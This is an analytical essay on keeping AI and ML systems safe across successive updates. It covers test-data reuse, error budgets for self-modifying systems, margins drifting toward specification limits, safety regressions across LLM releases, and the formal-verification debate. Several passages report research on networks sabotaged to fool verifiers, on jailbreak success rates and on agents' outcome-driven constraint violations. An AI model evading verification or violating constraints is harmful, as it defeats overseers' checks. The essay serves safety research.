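*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who does this on purpose. The test set had 100 cases, and version 0 was already the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes, raising or lowering the weights of irrelevant variables and going further in any direction that won approval. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random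 negative one.

With an ordinary test of each change at a significance level of 0.1, the developer got at least one inferior version approved in 75 per cent of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025. Rules that corrected for the whole series of tests kept the chance of approving any inferior version to the intended 10 per cent.

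Most remedies limit what the developer learns from each test. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions, rounds results so that small differences disappear. The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues, adds random noise to results. According to Feng, Pennello and colleagues, the theoretical guarantees for such methods require test sets too large for many medical uses.

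Their own method reveals only whether a version passed. Even that is a lot of information over a long series, because the developer can react differently to each sequence of passes and failures. A series of 15 proposals could therefore involve any of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. The simplest correction divides the error allowance equally among all of them, which leaves about 0.000003 per test if the total is 0.1.

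Recycling makes this less severe. When a version passes, its share of the allowance moves to later tests. This is valid because the guarantee covers the chance of making any bad approval at all. A correct approval leaves the version's share unused, and after a bad one the guarantee has already failed, so later mistakes make no difference to it.

The correction can be smaller still if the developer describes in advance how it will update the model. The method secretly evaluates the versions this plan would produce and compares the real versions with them. The closer the real updates stay to the plan, the less the developer can exploit the test set, and the less correction the tests need.

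In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests of mostly beneficial updates, the simplest correction approved two updates on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and adding the advance plan raised it to 5.5. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with the simplest correction. When the task was to predict episodes of low blood pressure from hospital records, the methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller. The FDA also lists a research project on approving updates with a single benchmark data set.

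A specification can be reused without this loss of reliability if a verifier checks it by proof. A developer who adjusts a version until it passes ends up with one that satisfies the specification, however many attempts it took.

### Error budgets for self-modifying systems

Recent work applies the same ideas to AI systems that propose changes to themselves. It often starts from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces that proof with a statistical test and cites the bio-creep study as a main predecessor.

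The method sets one error budget δ for the system's entire life and divides it among the tests. For example, the level of test k can be

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

The sum of these levels never exceeds δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 0.05, the first test has a level of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is then at most 5 per cent.

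Wu and colleagues compare each candidate only with the current version, as Reset does, but their method avoids bio-creep because it has no tolerance and judges every version by the same single measure. If every accepted version scores higher than its predecessor, it also scores higher than all earlier versions. A developer who allows trade-offs between several measures, or updates that merely do no harm, loses this protection.

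The strict budget required more evaluations in the experiments. In one experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical integration method, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. Adopting every change that looked good in a quick screening led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. With the budget, no run adopted such a change, and the share of tasks solved rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the program needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change at a level of 0.05, with no overall budget, also produced no errors and took fewer evaluations.

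In simulations with artificial data, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes that had no effect, and it also blocked some real improvements. Wu and colleagues say that a lower error rate in these tests does not mean much less harm.

They also trained an image classifier for two rounds. The first candidate improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on the confirmation images and passed. The second seemed to be 0.4 points better during development, but it did not improve accuracy on the confirmation images and failed. It would also have failed at a level of 0.05, so the experiment shows that the procedure works on a real model, but not that the lifetime budget helps.

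### Can approvals continue forever?

Under a lifetime error budget, each test needs more cases than the last to have the same chance of accepting an improved version. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for one standard test. By their calculation, about 51,000 cases would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of accepting a version that is two percentage points more accurate on the first test, rising to 82,000 on the tenth and 113,000 on the hundredth. This growth is slow, so a developer with a steady supply of new data could continue for a long time. Shrinking improvements are a bigger obstacle, because halving the gain in accuracy quadruples the number of cases.

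If the evidence available for each test is limited, approvals eventually stop. Wu and colleagues prove this when the evidence can favour a good version over a useless one by at most a fixed factor. The chance of accepting a good version is then at most that factor times the test's level. The levels have a finite sum, so the expected number of approvals is also finite.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), a single-author preprint, reaches a similar conclusion and compares statistical tests with proofs. Suppose a system proposes a million changes and may accept one unsafe change on average, so each test can have a false acceptance rate of one in a million. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap heavily, with averages one standard deviation apart, a test that strict accepts only about 87 of every million safe changes. A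 sound verifier accepts no unsafe changes, so it uses none of the error budget. If it can prove that half of the safe changes are safe, it accepts 500,000 of every million.

The contrast assumes that the quality of the statistical evidence stays fixed over the million proposals and that the verifier has a success rate of one half, which is optimistic for large models. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens allowed changes to 147,456 added parameters and reports that the verifier accepted 35 per cent of the safe changes. The verifier's guarantee relied on an estimate of how strongly the model reacts to changes in its parameters. With proven limits on that reaction instead of estimates, the method worked only for up to 17,408 parameters.

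Several other proposals for self-modifying systems combine a test with further restrictions. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds a cap on how complex a model the system can become, because finite data cannot support reliable learning over an unlimited range of models. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) keeps the underlying language model frozen and tests changes to a small adapter and the surrounding software against a fixed error budget. On 52 programming tasks, the full system solved four more than a control with one model and five more with another, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the language model fixed and derives a ceiling on performance that depends on the costs of verification and evaluation.

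## Do updates move versions toward the edge of the specification?

A fixed check may allow versions to move toward the edge of the specification even if nothing causes them to. A short proof settles whether the check allows this movement. Whether real updates cause it depends on what developers want from each new version, and the evidence is mixed.

### A fixed check accepts any series inside the envelope

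If a rule evaluates each version on its own, earlier versions don't affect the result. A complete verifier therefore passes any series of versions inside the envelope, in any order.

In some of those series, the margin falls at every step, as it does in versions 0 to 2 of the small network. If later updates keep halving the distance between the first unit's outgoing weight and −3, the margin keeps halving too but never reaches zero, so every version passes, however long the series runs.

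The rule would also pass the first hundred of these versions in reverse order, with the margin rising instead of falling. Both orders produce a hundred passes, so the record of passes doesn't show which way the margin is moving. An incomplete verifier accepts fewer versions, but the same argument applies to those it can certify.

None of this makes a falling series likely. The check only removes versions that violate the specification. Whether the series falls among the versions that pass depends on which versions are proposed, much as approved performance rose and fell with the proposals under the Baseline rule in the bio-creep simulations.

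### Three series that all pass

Consider a model with a single adjustable parameter x and a margin of 1 − x. Version 0 has x = 0.3, so its margin is 0.7. Each update changes x by 0.1.

In the first case, performance equals x, and the developer makes every update that improves performance. After seven updates, x is 1 and the margin is zero, so the eighth update fails the check. With steps of 0.2, the series would stop at x = 0.9 after three updates, unless the developer tried a smaller step after the next one failed.

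In the second case, performance is x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.5. It rises from 0.21 to 0.24 to 0.25 over two updates, and a third would lower it to 0.24, so the developer stops with a margin of 0.5. A somewhat looser or stricter specification would not have changed where this series ends.

In the third case, each update is equally likely to raise or lower x, and the developer deploys every version that passes. The chance that the series has reached the edge is 1 in 128 after seven updates, about 12 per cent after 20 and about 48 per cent after 100. At the edge, half the proposed versions fail the check and the other half are further inside the specification, so the series can only stay there or move back toward the interior.

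### When the best permitted version lies on the edge

The first two cases differ in where performance would be highest if there were no specification. To state this generally, write p(θ) for the performance of a version and m(θ) for its margin. The developer wants to

maximise p(θ) subject to m(θ) ≥ 0

Suppose both functions are concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never rises above the graph. If the unconstrained optimum lies outside the envelope, the best permitted version has a margin of zero.

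The proof is by contradiction. Let A be the best permitted version and B the unconstrained optimum, and suppose that A has a positive margin. B lies outside the envelope and performs better than A. Since performance is concave, every version on the straight line between A and B also performs better than A. A small enough step from A along that line keeps the margin positive, so some permitted version performs better than A. This contradicts the choice of A as the best permitted version, so A's margin must be zero.

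If the unconstrained optimum lies inside the envelope, it is also the best permitted version, and its margin can be any size. In the first case above, performance keeps improving beyond x = 1, so the constraint binds. In the second, performance peaks at x = 0.5, inside the envelope.

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, measures how strongly the constraint binds. It is the rate at which the best achievable performance would rise if a regulator relaxed the specification slightly. It equals 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

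The condition describes where successive improvements lead if the developer keeps optimising. The margin can rise on the way there, and many developers stop once a model is good enough. A real network's performance is also not concave in its parameters, so training can stall at a local peak well inside the envelope. The condition still suggests an experiment in which a developer trains a model for performance alone and checks whether it violates the specification. If it does, further optimisation will probably push permitted versions toward the edge.

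### Constrained reinforcement learning

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning run this experiment routinely. A policy earns reward for a task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, and its average cost per episode must stay below a limit. The margin is the limit minus the average cost, so unlike the margins above, it describes the average case rather than the worst case.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit was 25 steps with an unsafe interaction. Policies trained without the limit earned high returns (total reward per episode) by taking unsafe actions, so the policy with the highest return appears to break the limit. Across 18 environments,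 one standard constrained method exceeded the limit by only 2.6 per cent as much as its unconstrained counterpart, but earned only 24 per cent of the return.

That last measure counts every policy below the limit as zero, so it treats a cost of 24 the same as a cost of 2. We need the costs themselves to tell whether policies settle at the limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports them for eight tasks from a successor to Safety Gym. In the first four, a robot navigates around hazards. In the others, a simulated body runs as fast as it can under a speed restriction. The researchers trained policies at two cost limits per task and averaged the results over ten runs.

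| Task | Lower limit | Cost | Return | Higher limit | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 9.6 | 42.4 | 25 | 19.9 | 41.8 |
| Goal | 10 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 25 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Button | 10 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 25 | 26.7 | 5.6 |
| Push | 10 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 25 | 25.4 | 4.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 24.5 | 1,683 | 400 | 357.8 | 1,683 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 22.6 | 3,128 | 400 | 381.7 | 3,400 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 22.3 | 2,746 | 400 | 315.4 | 2,940 |
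| Ant | 25 | 27.8 | 3,387 | 400 | 323.5 | 2,727 |

The cost rose with the limit in every task. In Goal, the higher limit more than tripled the return, as one would expect from a binding constraint. In Hopper, the cost rose about fifteenfold, but the return did not change.

The training method helps to explain why policies use up an allowance that gains them nothing. It maximises return minus λ times the cost above the limit, and adjusts λ as training proceeds:

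new λ = old λ + η·(cost − limit), but never below 0

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. While the policy is safer than the limit requires, λ falls and unsafe behaviour is penalised less. The penalty can keep falling until unsafe behaviour rises back to the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact best response for λ in the standard formula as "bang-bang", meaning that it jumps between no penalty below the limit and the maximum penalty above it.

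Spoor and colleagues found policies much further inside the limit when they kept the multiplier λ fixed. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, a fixed λ gave a return of 2,862 at a cost of 4.8, compared with 2,746 at a cost of 22.3 when λ was adjusted automatically. The pattern was the same on Circle at that limit. On Hopper and Walker2d, a fixed λ also kept the cost below 7, but the average return was about 23 per cent lower on Hopper and 15 per cent lower on Walker2d. The returns vary a lot between runs, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

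Other methods and benchmarks give similar results. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that rely on vision, reports that the same kind of method stays close to its cost limit at several different limits, and that tighter limits bring lower rewards. Constrained policy optimization, an alternative method, limits the cost predicted after each update. In the simplified form given by the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy with a cost of 5 and a limit of 25 may raise its cost by up to 20 in one update, provided the policy doesn't change too much. Each training step thus faces the same check, regardless of how much margin the last step used.

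These figures describe the end of training, not a trend over versions, because nobody deployed the intermediate policies or put them through a release check. Four of the eight policies with a limit of 25 finished slightly above it on average, so a strict check would have rejected them. A developer who trained every version this way would start with version 0 already close to the limit, leaving little room for later versions to move toward it. The results are better evidence that optimisation uses up a known allowance than that a series of updates does so gradually.

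### Fine-tuning for other goals

Developers often fine-tune a model for something unrelated to its specification, such as a new language or subject. Neither the training data nor the objective then concerns safety, so one might expect the margin to vary randomly, as in the third case.

The evidence suggests that updates tend to move versions toward the edge of the specification. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning quickly erodes many safeguards in large models, even when users have no malicious intent. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of code written by language models, cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training more for some categories of harm than for others. The Frozen Lake experiment described earlier is a small example, since unconstrained tuning usually made the policy unsafe on its original grid.

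A possible explanation is that the starting point is unusual. A model that has just been through safety training may be near a peak of whatever safety measure the training used, where almost any change lowers that measure. Suppose the margin falls with the square of the distance from the peak, and the updates are random, independent and equal in size. The average squared distance then grows in proportion to the number of updates, and so does the average loss of margin. With a margin of 0.7 at the peak and an average loss of 0.1 per update, the average margin reaches zero after seven updates, as quickly as in the first case, although nobody gains from approaching the edge. A check that rejects violating versions would slow the last part of this fall.

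Feng, Emerson and Simon list further reasons why well-meant updates can make medical software worse. Developers may simplify a model, use fewer inputs to save money, or repeatedly overfit to the training data. A model can also lose accuracy because its training data no longer represent current patients. Feng and colleagues assume these possible causes in their simulations rather than measuring them.

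The fine-tuning results compare a model before and after a change, usually a single round of training. They don't show whether a second or tenth round would weaken its safeguards by as much again. Most also don't include a release check. Migration consists of losses small enough to pass such a check, whereas a model that lost all its safeguards would fail a reasonable specification.

### Safety across successive releases

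Studies of commercial model families come closer to a real series of versions, though most compare only two releases. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four families and had people rate how harmful the answers were. The newer models were easier to attack in the GPT family (GPT-4o to GPT-5) and the Claude family (Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5), and harder to attack in the Pixtral family. The paper also reports an improvement for Qwen, but the attack rates it lists for the two Qwen models are almost equal. Its percentage changes for the other families do not match the listed rates either, so only the directions of those changes are reliable.

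The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, so some of the increase in harmful answers may come from an effort to make the models more useful. That would resemble the first case, where better performance reduces the margin. Ford and colleagues could not attribute the changes to particular training choices because they had access only to the models' outputs.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five families and rose in four. The increases were clearest for Grok, at 22.8 percentage points, and GPT, at 14.9. These are again before-and-after comparisons, and the near-even split does not suggest that newer models are generally less safe.

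Longer series show why two versions are not enough to establish a trend. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models. An evolutionary search developed attacks against each model separately, and a language model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column comes from a simpler test that used the same 400 prompts on every model, without evolving them.

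| Generation | All evolved attacks | Cybercrime | Misinformation | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0 | 47.2 | 16.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7 | 83.3 | 79.6 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 52.8 | 4.6 |

Gemma 3 was the easiest version to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest, so comparing only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 would have shown a decline in safety, while comparing only Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 would have shown an improvement. Although Gemma 4 was the safest overall, misinformation attacks succeeded about seven times as often against it as against Gemma 1. If a specification set a separate limit for each category of attack, a new version could come closer to failing on misinformation even if attacks succeeded less often overall.

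Mitra ran each model only three times and so does not claim statistical significance. A second, larger judge agreed with 74 per cent of the "harmful" verdicts it reviewed. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters and gained the ability to process images, so they differ from one another much more than a model and its fine-tuned successor do.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* followed several model families over more than two stages and measured the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it is also secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was smaller in the newest versions than in the first, but it widened in between. The widening appeared with 50 attempts per task but not with one. On cross-site scripting, a common weakness in web code, the DeepSeek and Moonshot families moved in opposite directions.

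These two studies measure trends over versions, and neither finds a steady decline. But neither strictly measures a margin, since attack success and insecure code are average rates over sampled prompts, and no release had to meet a fixed limit on them. None of the studies discussed here tracked certified margins over a long series of real updates, so how often versions move toward the edge of a formal specification remains unknown.

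### Updates that raise the margin

Some updates move versions away from the edge because that is their purpose. In the one-parameter model, suppose the developer's goal is x plus w times the margin, where w is the importance of safety. This comes to

x + w·(1 − x) = w + (1 − w)·x

If w is greater than 1, the goal improves as x falls, and every update that improves the goal also raises the margin. Training for robustness has a similar effect when it penalises a network for its worst output in a region of inputs, because that output determines the margin.

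An update can increase a model's margin on one requirement of the specification and reduce it on another. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites research in which safety fine-tuning made models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their safeguards) but less robust on classification tasks.

Performance and safety can also improve together while a model is still far from the best possible trade-off. Yu and colleagues report policies with higher average reward and lower average cost than the human baseline in several HASARD settings, and the policies met the cost limits in all six settings tested. The comparison is with human players rather than an earlier version, but it shows that a better-performing policy need not be less safe. Early versions of a product may also have room to improve on both. Once a model reaches the best possible trade-off, any further gain in performance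 reduces the safety margin.

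## Does a small margin matter if every version passes?

Whether a small margin matters depends on how accurately the specification marks the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and on whether the proof holds for the system in use.

### Why a pass can be enough

Suppose the small network's output is the distance a controller keeps from an obstacle, harm occurs only if that distance falls below zero, and the proof is sound for the deployed network. Version 0 never comes closer than 2 metres, and version 2 never closer than half a metre. Neither hits the obstacle, so replacing one with the other does not reduce safety.

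Someone who is uneasy about a margin of half a metre is probably thinking of a hazard the specification leaves out, such as a gust of wind or a faulty sensor. On this argument, the specification should cover that hazard, for example by requiring a distance of at least 0.3 metres instead of 0. Once the specification covers every hazard that matters, extra distance has no further benefit.

A remark by Dalrymple and colleagues fits this view, although it isn't about margins or updates. They want safety specifications that can be satisfied completely, because that relieves the pressure to keep optimising. A system can completely satisfy "stay at least 0.3 metres away", whereas "stay as far away as possible" doesn't define how far is enough.

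Rejecting versions with small margins also has a downside. In the Goal task described earlier, lowering the cost limit from 25 to 10 cut the return by about 70 per cent. A developer who requires a larger margin may give up improvements of that size, or block a repair to another part of the model, without gaining any safety if the specification is right.

The argument is valid, but it depends on a correct specification and a proof that applies to the deployed system. If either is slightly wrong, the margin can absorb the error.

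### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ignoring this difference makes verification unsound. They efficiently found inputs that refuted a complete verifier's robustness claims.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether a cautious method leaves enough slack to absorb rounding. The method certifies a classifier's label for one image if, for every rival class,

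lead over the rival > L·ε

Here ε is how far the image may change, and L, a Lipschitz constant, limits how much the lead can change per unit of change in the image. The lead minus L·ε is a certified lower bound on the margin. The true margin is usually larger, because L·ε tends to overstate how far the lead can fall. A certificate can be false only if the rounding errors exceed the true margin.

On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for tiny changes, with ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of the test images found none at the standard values of 0.141 to 0.3. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at ε up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger. An update that lowers numerical precision can therefore use up more of the margin.

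When Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger, the slack was no longer enough. The altered digit classifier kept almost all its accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 370 certificates (7.9 per cent) were false. Murray's remedy is in effect a minimum margin that depends on the network. It calculates a limit on each network's rounding error and requires the lead to exceed L·ε by more than that limit.

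Sabotage can defeat any fixed margin. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks built to behave differently depending on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of operations. One was 98.11 per cent accurate at one precision and 0.11 per cent accurate at another. All eight verifiers tested failed to detect this manipulation.

A margin also doesn't protect against bugs in the verifier, which can produce a false bound of any size. Zhou and colleagues recall a 2023 competition in which one tool reported every property in a benchmark as proved. This result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The 2025 competition described by Kaulen and colleagues included planted counterexamples to catch such errors.

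### Gaps between the model and the world

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural networks that steer a small racing car using distance readings from a laser scanner. They used mathematical models of the car and the scanner to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls during a seven-second run with a right-angle turn. They then tested verified networks on the real car.

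With every reflective surface in the hallway covered, the car drove safely in about 90 per cent of runs. It crashed more often in the unmodified hallway, where laser beams bounced off some surfaces and gave false distances. The scanner model did not include this effect.

The 0.3 metres did not prevent these crashes. Some of that distance must cover the car's own body, since the model represents its position as a point. A false reading can also send the car off course by much more than a few tens of centimetres. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a different remedy for the same kind of car. The researchers learned a model of the scanner's noise from real scans, added a filter, and verified that the car could take the turn despite the noise.

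Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on. Errors in observations, memory or predicted dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learning world models whose error can be measured. A developer who knew the size of that error could use it to choose a margin.

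Specifications can also cover too narrow a range of inputs. The small network's proof covers sensor readings only up to 1, so it doesn't apply if the sensor returns a higher one. The table shows how large a reading each version can take before its output falls below zero.

| Version | Margin | Fall in output per unit of x, for positive x | Largest safe reading | Excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
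| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

The first update halves the margin but cuts the tolerated excess to a quarter, because it also makes the output fall faster. In this series, the updates remove more protection against unexpected inputs than the drop in margin suggests.

### Specifications that miss what people meant

Even with a perfect model of the world, a specification may not match what its writers intended. Dalrymple and colleagues count this mismatch among the main reasons to worry about advanced AI. Concepts such as harm are hard to define formally, so people use proxies that are easier to measure. A proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once a system optimises against it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly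 accurate, especially for systems that are good at optimising or planning.

Suppose a specification sets a vehicle's minimum distance from an obstacle's centre, when its writers meant the distance from the obstacle's surface. A version that stays well clear is safe despite the mistake. If developers keep optimising the vehicle for speed, later versions may pass as close to the obstacle as the specification allows and hit it. Versions that reach the specification's limit through optimisation are therefore more likely to expose such a mistake than versions that happen to fall anywhere within the limit.

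One response is to use a deliberately conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. A version that barely meets such a specification still has some margin before it becomes unsafe, but the specification also excludes some safe versions.

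### From margin to risk

A simple calculation shows when a small margin becomes dangerous. Suppose the specification puts the edge at 0, but the true edge is at an unknown value T. A version with margin m is unsafe if T is greater than m. If T follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the probabilities are as follows:

| Margin | Margin in standard deviations | Probability that a passing version is unsafe |
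|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.00003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Whether a small margin matters depends on its size relative to the error. A fall in the margin from 2 to 1 has no practical effect here, because both values are many standard deviations from the edge, but a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the risk about sevenfold.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the standard deviation were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the risk at a margin of 0.20 would be 0.023 instead of 0.00003. Some mistakes also can't be modelled as a small shift of the edge. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance that the specification omits a hazard that would make every version fail, the risk is at least 1 per cent at any margin.

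### Why a long record of passes does not help

Every version is checked against the same specification, so they all share its error. Suppose 100 versions each have a margin of 0.10. If each had its own independent error, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one was unsafe. With a shared error, that chance is 2.3 per cent, but if one version is unsafe, all 100 are. If the margins differ, the chance that at least one version is unsafe equals the risk for the version with the smallest margin.

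The passes are strong evidence that the versions meet the specification, but they give no information about T or whether the specification is right. The verifier compares each version with the specified edge, so 100 passes are just as likely if the true edge is at 0.15 as if it is at −0.15.

Experience in use can provide such evidence, but the evidence is weaker for versions with smaller margins. Suppose a version with a margin of 0.10 has operated safely, even under the worst conditions covered. The true edge, T, can then be no higher than 0.10. For a new version with a margin of 0.05, this lowers the risk only from 0.159 to 0.139, because most of that risk comes from values of T between 0.05 and 0.10, which the older version's safe operation does not rule out.

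Dalrymple and colleagues regard reuse as an advantage because it spreads the cost of developing specifications and verification methods over many systems. But a mistake in a reused specification or method affects the check of every new version until someone corrects it.

### The dispute over formal guarantees for AI

An argument about the guaranteed safe AI proposal centers on how large these errors are and whether anyone can bound them. The debate is mostly about checking an AI system's outputs or actions rather than comparing successive versions.

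Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof about the physical world covers only a simplified representation of it. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and a prover would also need detailed data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars mission, where the guarantee covered the lander's software but not the landing itself.

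Dickson also thinks most advocates are promising failure rates of 0 per cent. Agustín Martínez-Suñé replies that this misdescribes the proposal, because a safety specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library, says that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather analyse specific threats directly, and he dismisses as irrelevant conclusions that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Murray's results suggest that this dismissal is too sweeping for small, ordinarily trained classifiers, but they support it for manipulated ones.

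Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the main objection. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, they argue, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for the model's uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

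With ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. It counts every model error as a possible failure. Errors smaller than the margin do no harm, so a system with a large margin may be safer than the formula suggests.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, mainly argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, which can be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. Similarly, a check on synthetic viruses could reject any virus with a protein that could get it into human cells. Like most conservative rules, this would also reject some useful cases, here certain gene therapies.

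Ammann also relies on monitoring. If observations depart from the model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still return the system to safety over the next few steps. The required distance from danger then depends on what the backup can do; a car, for example, would need enough room to brake.

One commenter on Ammann's post doubts that anyone can produce useful models of this kind for complex systems, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed in the guarantee. The second objection is weak because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. A stronger objection from the same commenter is that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general to show that it is important.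 Ammann accepts that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies in the comments that every engineering discipline simplifies the world enough to design reliable systems. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving DNA sequences safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that a synthesis machine needs only to refuse any sequence not on a list that a biosafety board has approved. This is much easier to prove, but the board can still make mistakes.

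Both sides accept that the model differs from the world. If modellers can bound the difference, developers can set a margin that covers it. If they can't, a larger margin still protects against small errors, but nobody can say how large it needs to be.

### Testing the reply "write a stricter specification"

A developer who expects the specification to be slightly wrong can move the limit. With the error distribution above, if the developer raises the minimum output from 0 to 0.15, a version exactly at the new limit has a risk of about 1 in 740. If that risk is acceptable, so is the risk of every version that passes, and the argument for ignoring any further margin applies again.

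The buffer has to cover the right kind of error. Raising the required output protects only indirectly against readings outside the covered range, so the direct remedy is to widen the range. If the small network's specification covered readings from −1.2 to 1.2, version 2 would pass with a margin of zero and version 3 would fail.

Developers also have to keep the buffer in place. It may seem unnecessary once every version passes and the limit is holding back performance. But lowering the required buffer from 0.15 to 0.10 and then to 0.05 would remove most of the protection, even if each change seemed small.

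Updates can approach the stricter limit just as they approached the old one, so the developer has to choose the buffer for a version at the limit, not for version 0. Suppose version 0's output is at least 0.30 and ten updates lower this minimum to 0.15. Under the same assumptions, the risk rises from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 740, even though every version passes the stricter check.

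## Which cross-version properties catch the movement?

A stricter specification limits how far the margin can fall, but the developer has to compare versions to see that it is falling. The choice of comparison determines how early the developer detects a fall and how many harmless updates they reject.

### A fall is a property of the series

Suppose a version has a margin of 0.34. The update raised the margin if the previous version had 0.31, and lowered it if the previous version had 0.37. A check that uses only the new version has the same information in both cases, so it must return the same result.

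Computer security has a general theory of conditions like this. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a condition on single executions of a program a "trace property". One example is that the program never writes to the network after reading a file, which a tool can check one execution at a time. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of executions, such as a limit of one second on the mean response time over all executions. Whether a three-second response is acceptable under that limit depends on how fast the others were.

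The theory mostly concerns the executions of one system, but it also covers policies on several systems, such as a requirement that they all do the same job with different code. Clarkson and Schneider turn such a policy into a hyperproperty of a single combined system, in which each execution joins one execution from every member. They don't discuss model updates, but a series of versions fits this construction. Because the combined system keeps its members in order, a condition on it can distinguish a rising series from a falling one.

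### Separate margins or a joint analysis

A limit on how far the margin may fall requires only one number per version. A developer can compute the old margin today and the new one next month, even with a different verifier, and subtract. It doesn't matter if the two versions have their lowest outputs at different inputs.

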